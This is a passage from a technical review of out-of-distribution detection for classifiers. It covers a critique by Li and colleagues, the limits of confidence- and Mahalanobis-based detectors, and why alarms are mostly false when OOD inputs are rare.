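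All these assumptions concern natural shifts, which nobody designed to escape detection. An adversary can optimise inputs to match the monitored statistics, so results on natural shifts do not carry over to adversarial ones.

### Unusual codes and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues' broader objection is that detectors don't directly measure what their users want to know, which is whether an input comes from another distribution. Mahalanobis distance measures whether the input has unusual features, and a classifier's confidence measures whether it is hard to label. An ImageNet photograph that shows objects from several classes is hard to label but comes from the training distribution. Li and colleagues found that scores based on the logits distinguished such photographs from those in ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes, with AUROCs of only about 0.6.

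To find out how much of the difficulty comes from missing information, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar codes from OOD codes, using examples of both. They call its remaining error irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was above 5 per cent even for the largest DINOv2 model, an image encoder trained without labels on internet-scale data.

"Irreducible error" is too strong a term, because other methods can make fewer errors than a linear classifier. If OOD codes surrounded the familiar ones evenly at twice the distance from the centre, Mahalanobis distance could separate them almost perfectly, while a linear classifier would do no better than chance. The true irreducible error may therefore be smaller than the linear classifier's. An error of 5 per cent would also be compatible with an AUROC of 0.95, which is better than most detectors achieve on similar images.

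A larger part of the error came from not knowing which directions to examine. Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation for familiar and OOD codes together, then kept the number of directions that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on images of textures and on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals. The codes often contain evidence that an input is OOD, but finding it requires some knowledge of the OOD inputs, which is a practical counterpart to the impossibility theorem.

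One reply is that unusual features are worth detecting wherever the image came from. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that the classifier tends to make errors where those features have low probability. Someone deciding when to distrust a classifier may care more about whether an image's features are unusual than about the image's source.

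One of the critique's examples suggests the same. BART, a language model, was trained on the MultiNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A detector based on its confidence scores missed about 95 per cent of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, which is no better than chance at the threshold used. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, so high confidence on its examples is not necessarily a mistake.

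The objection is also weaker for batches. A two-sample test on codes compares two distributions, so it can detect a change even if each code looks ordinary on its own. It still can't detect a change that affects only what the encoder discards.

Li and colleagues conclude that new methods should at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how common OOD inputs are and on their density, which is usually unknown.

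### When OOD inputs are rare

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is OOD, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of OOD inputs and 1 per cent of familiar ones. Among a million inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 familiar inputs. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

If the scores of both groups are Gaussian with equal variance, this detector's AUROC is about 0.995, higher than that of most single-input detectors in the earlier sections. AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, so a high AUROC does not rule out the problem.

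Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also causes the detector to miss more OOD inputs. Under the same Gaussian assumption, making half the alarms correct would require a threshold that catches about 36 per cent of OOD inputs and flags about one familiar input in 28,000. Checking that false-alarm rate would take millions of held-out familiar inputs, since a million would produce only about 36 false alarms.

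This difficulty tends not to show up in benchmarks. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) notes that anomalies are very rare in most real settings, but in some benchmark examples a single marked anomaly covers more than half the test data. Comparisons of image detectors also commonly use thousands of OOD images at a time.

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if they are quick to check. In the example, someone who reviews only the flagged inputs, about 1 per cent of the total, will find 90 per cent of the OOD ones. A second detector could do some of the reviewing. If it had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, about 45 per cent of the inputs flagged by both would be OOD. Detectors that use the same codes are unlikely to have independent errors, because an unusual in-distribution photograph, such as one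 with a plain background, may set off both.

Shifts that last are much easier to detect reliably. If a camera breaks, every later image is affected, so the single-input alarms accumulate quickly. The detector would raise about 90 alarms in a window of 100 affected images, while fewer than one in ten million windows of 100 independent familiar images would produce even ten.

Pooling inputs into batches does little to detect isolated OOD inputs. If one input in 10,000 is OOD, about 98 per cent of batches of 200 contain none, so a batch test has nothing to detect in them.
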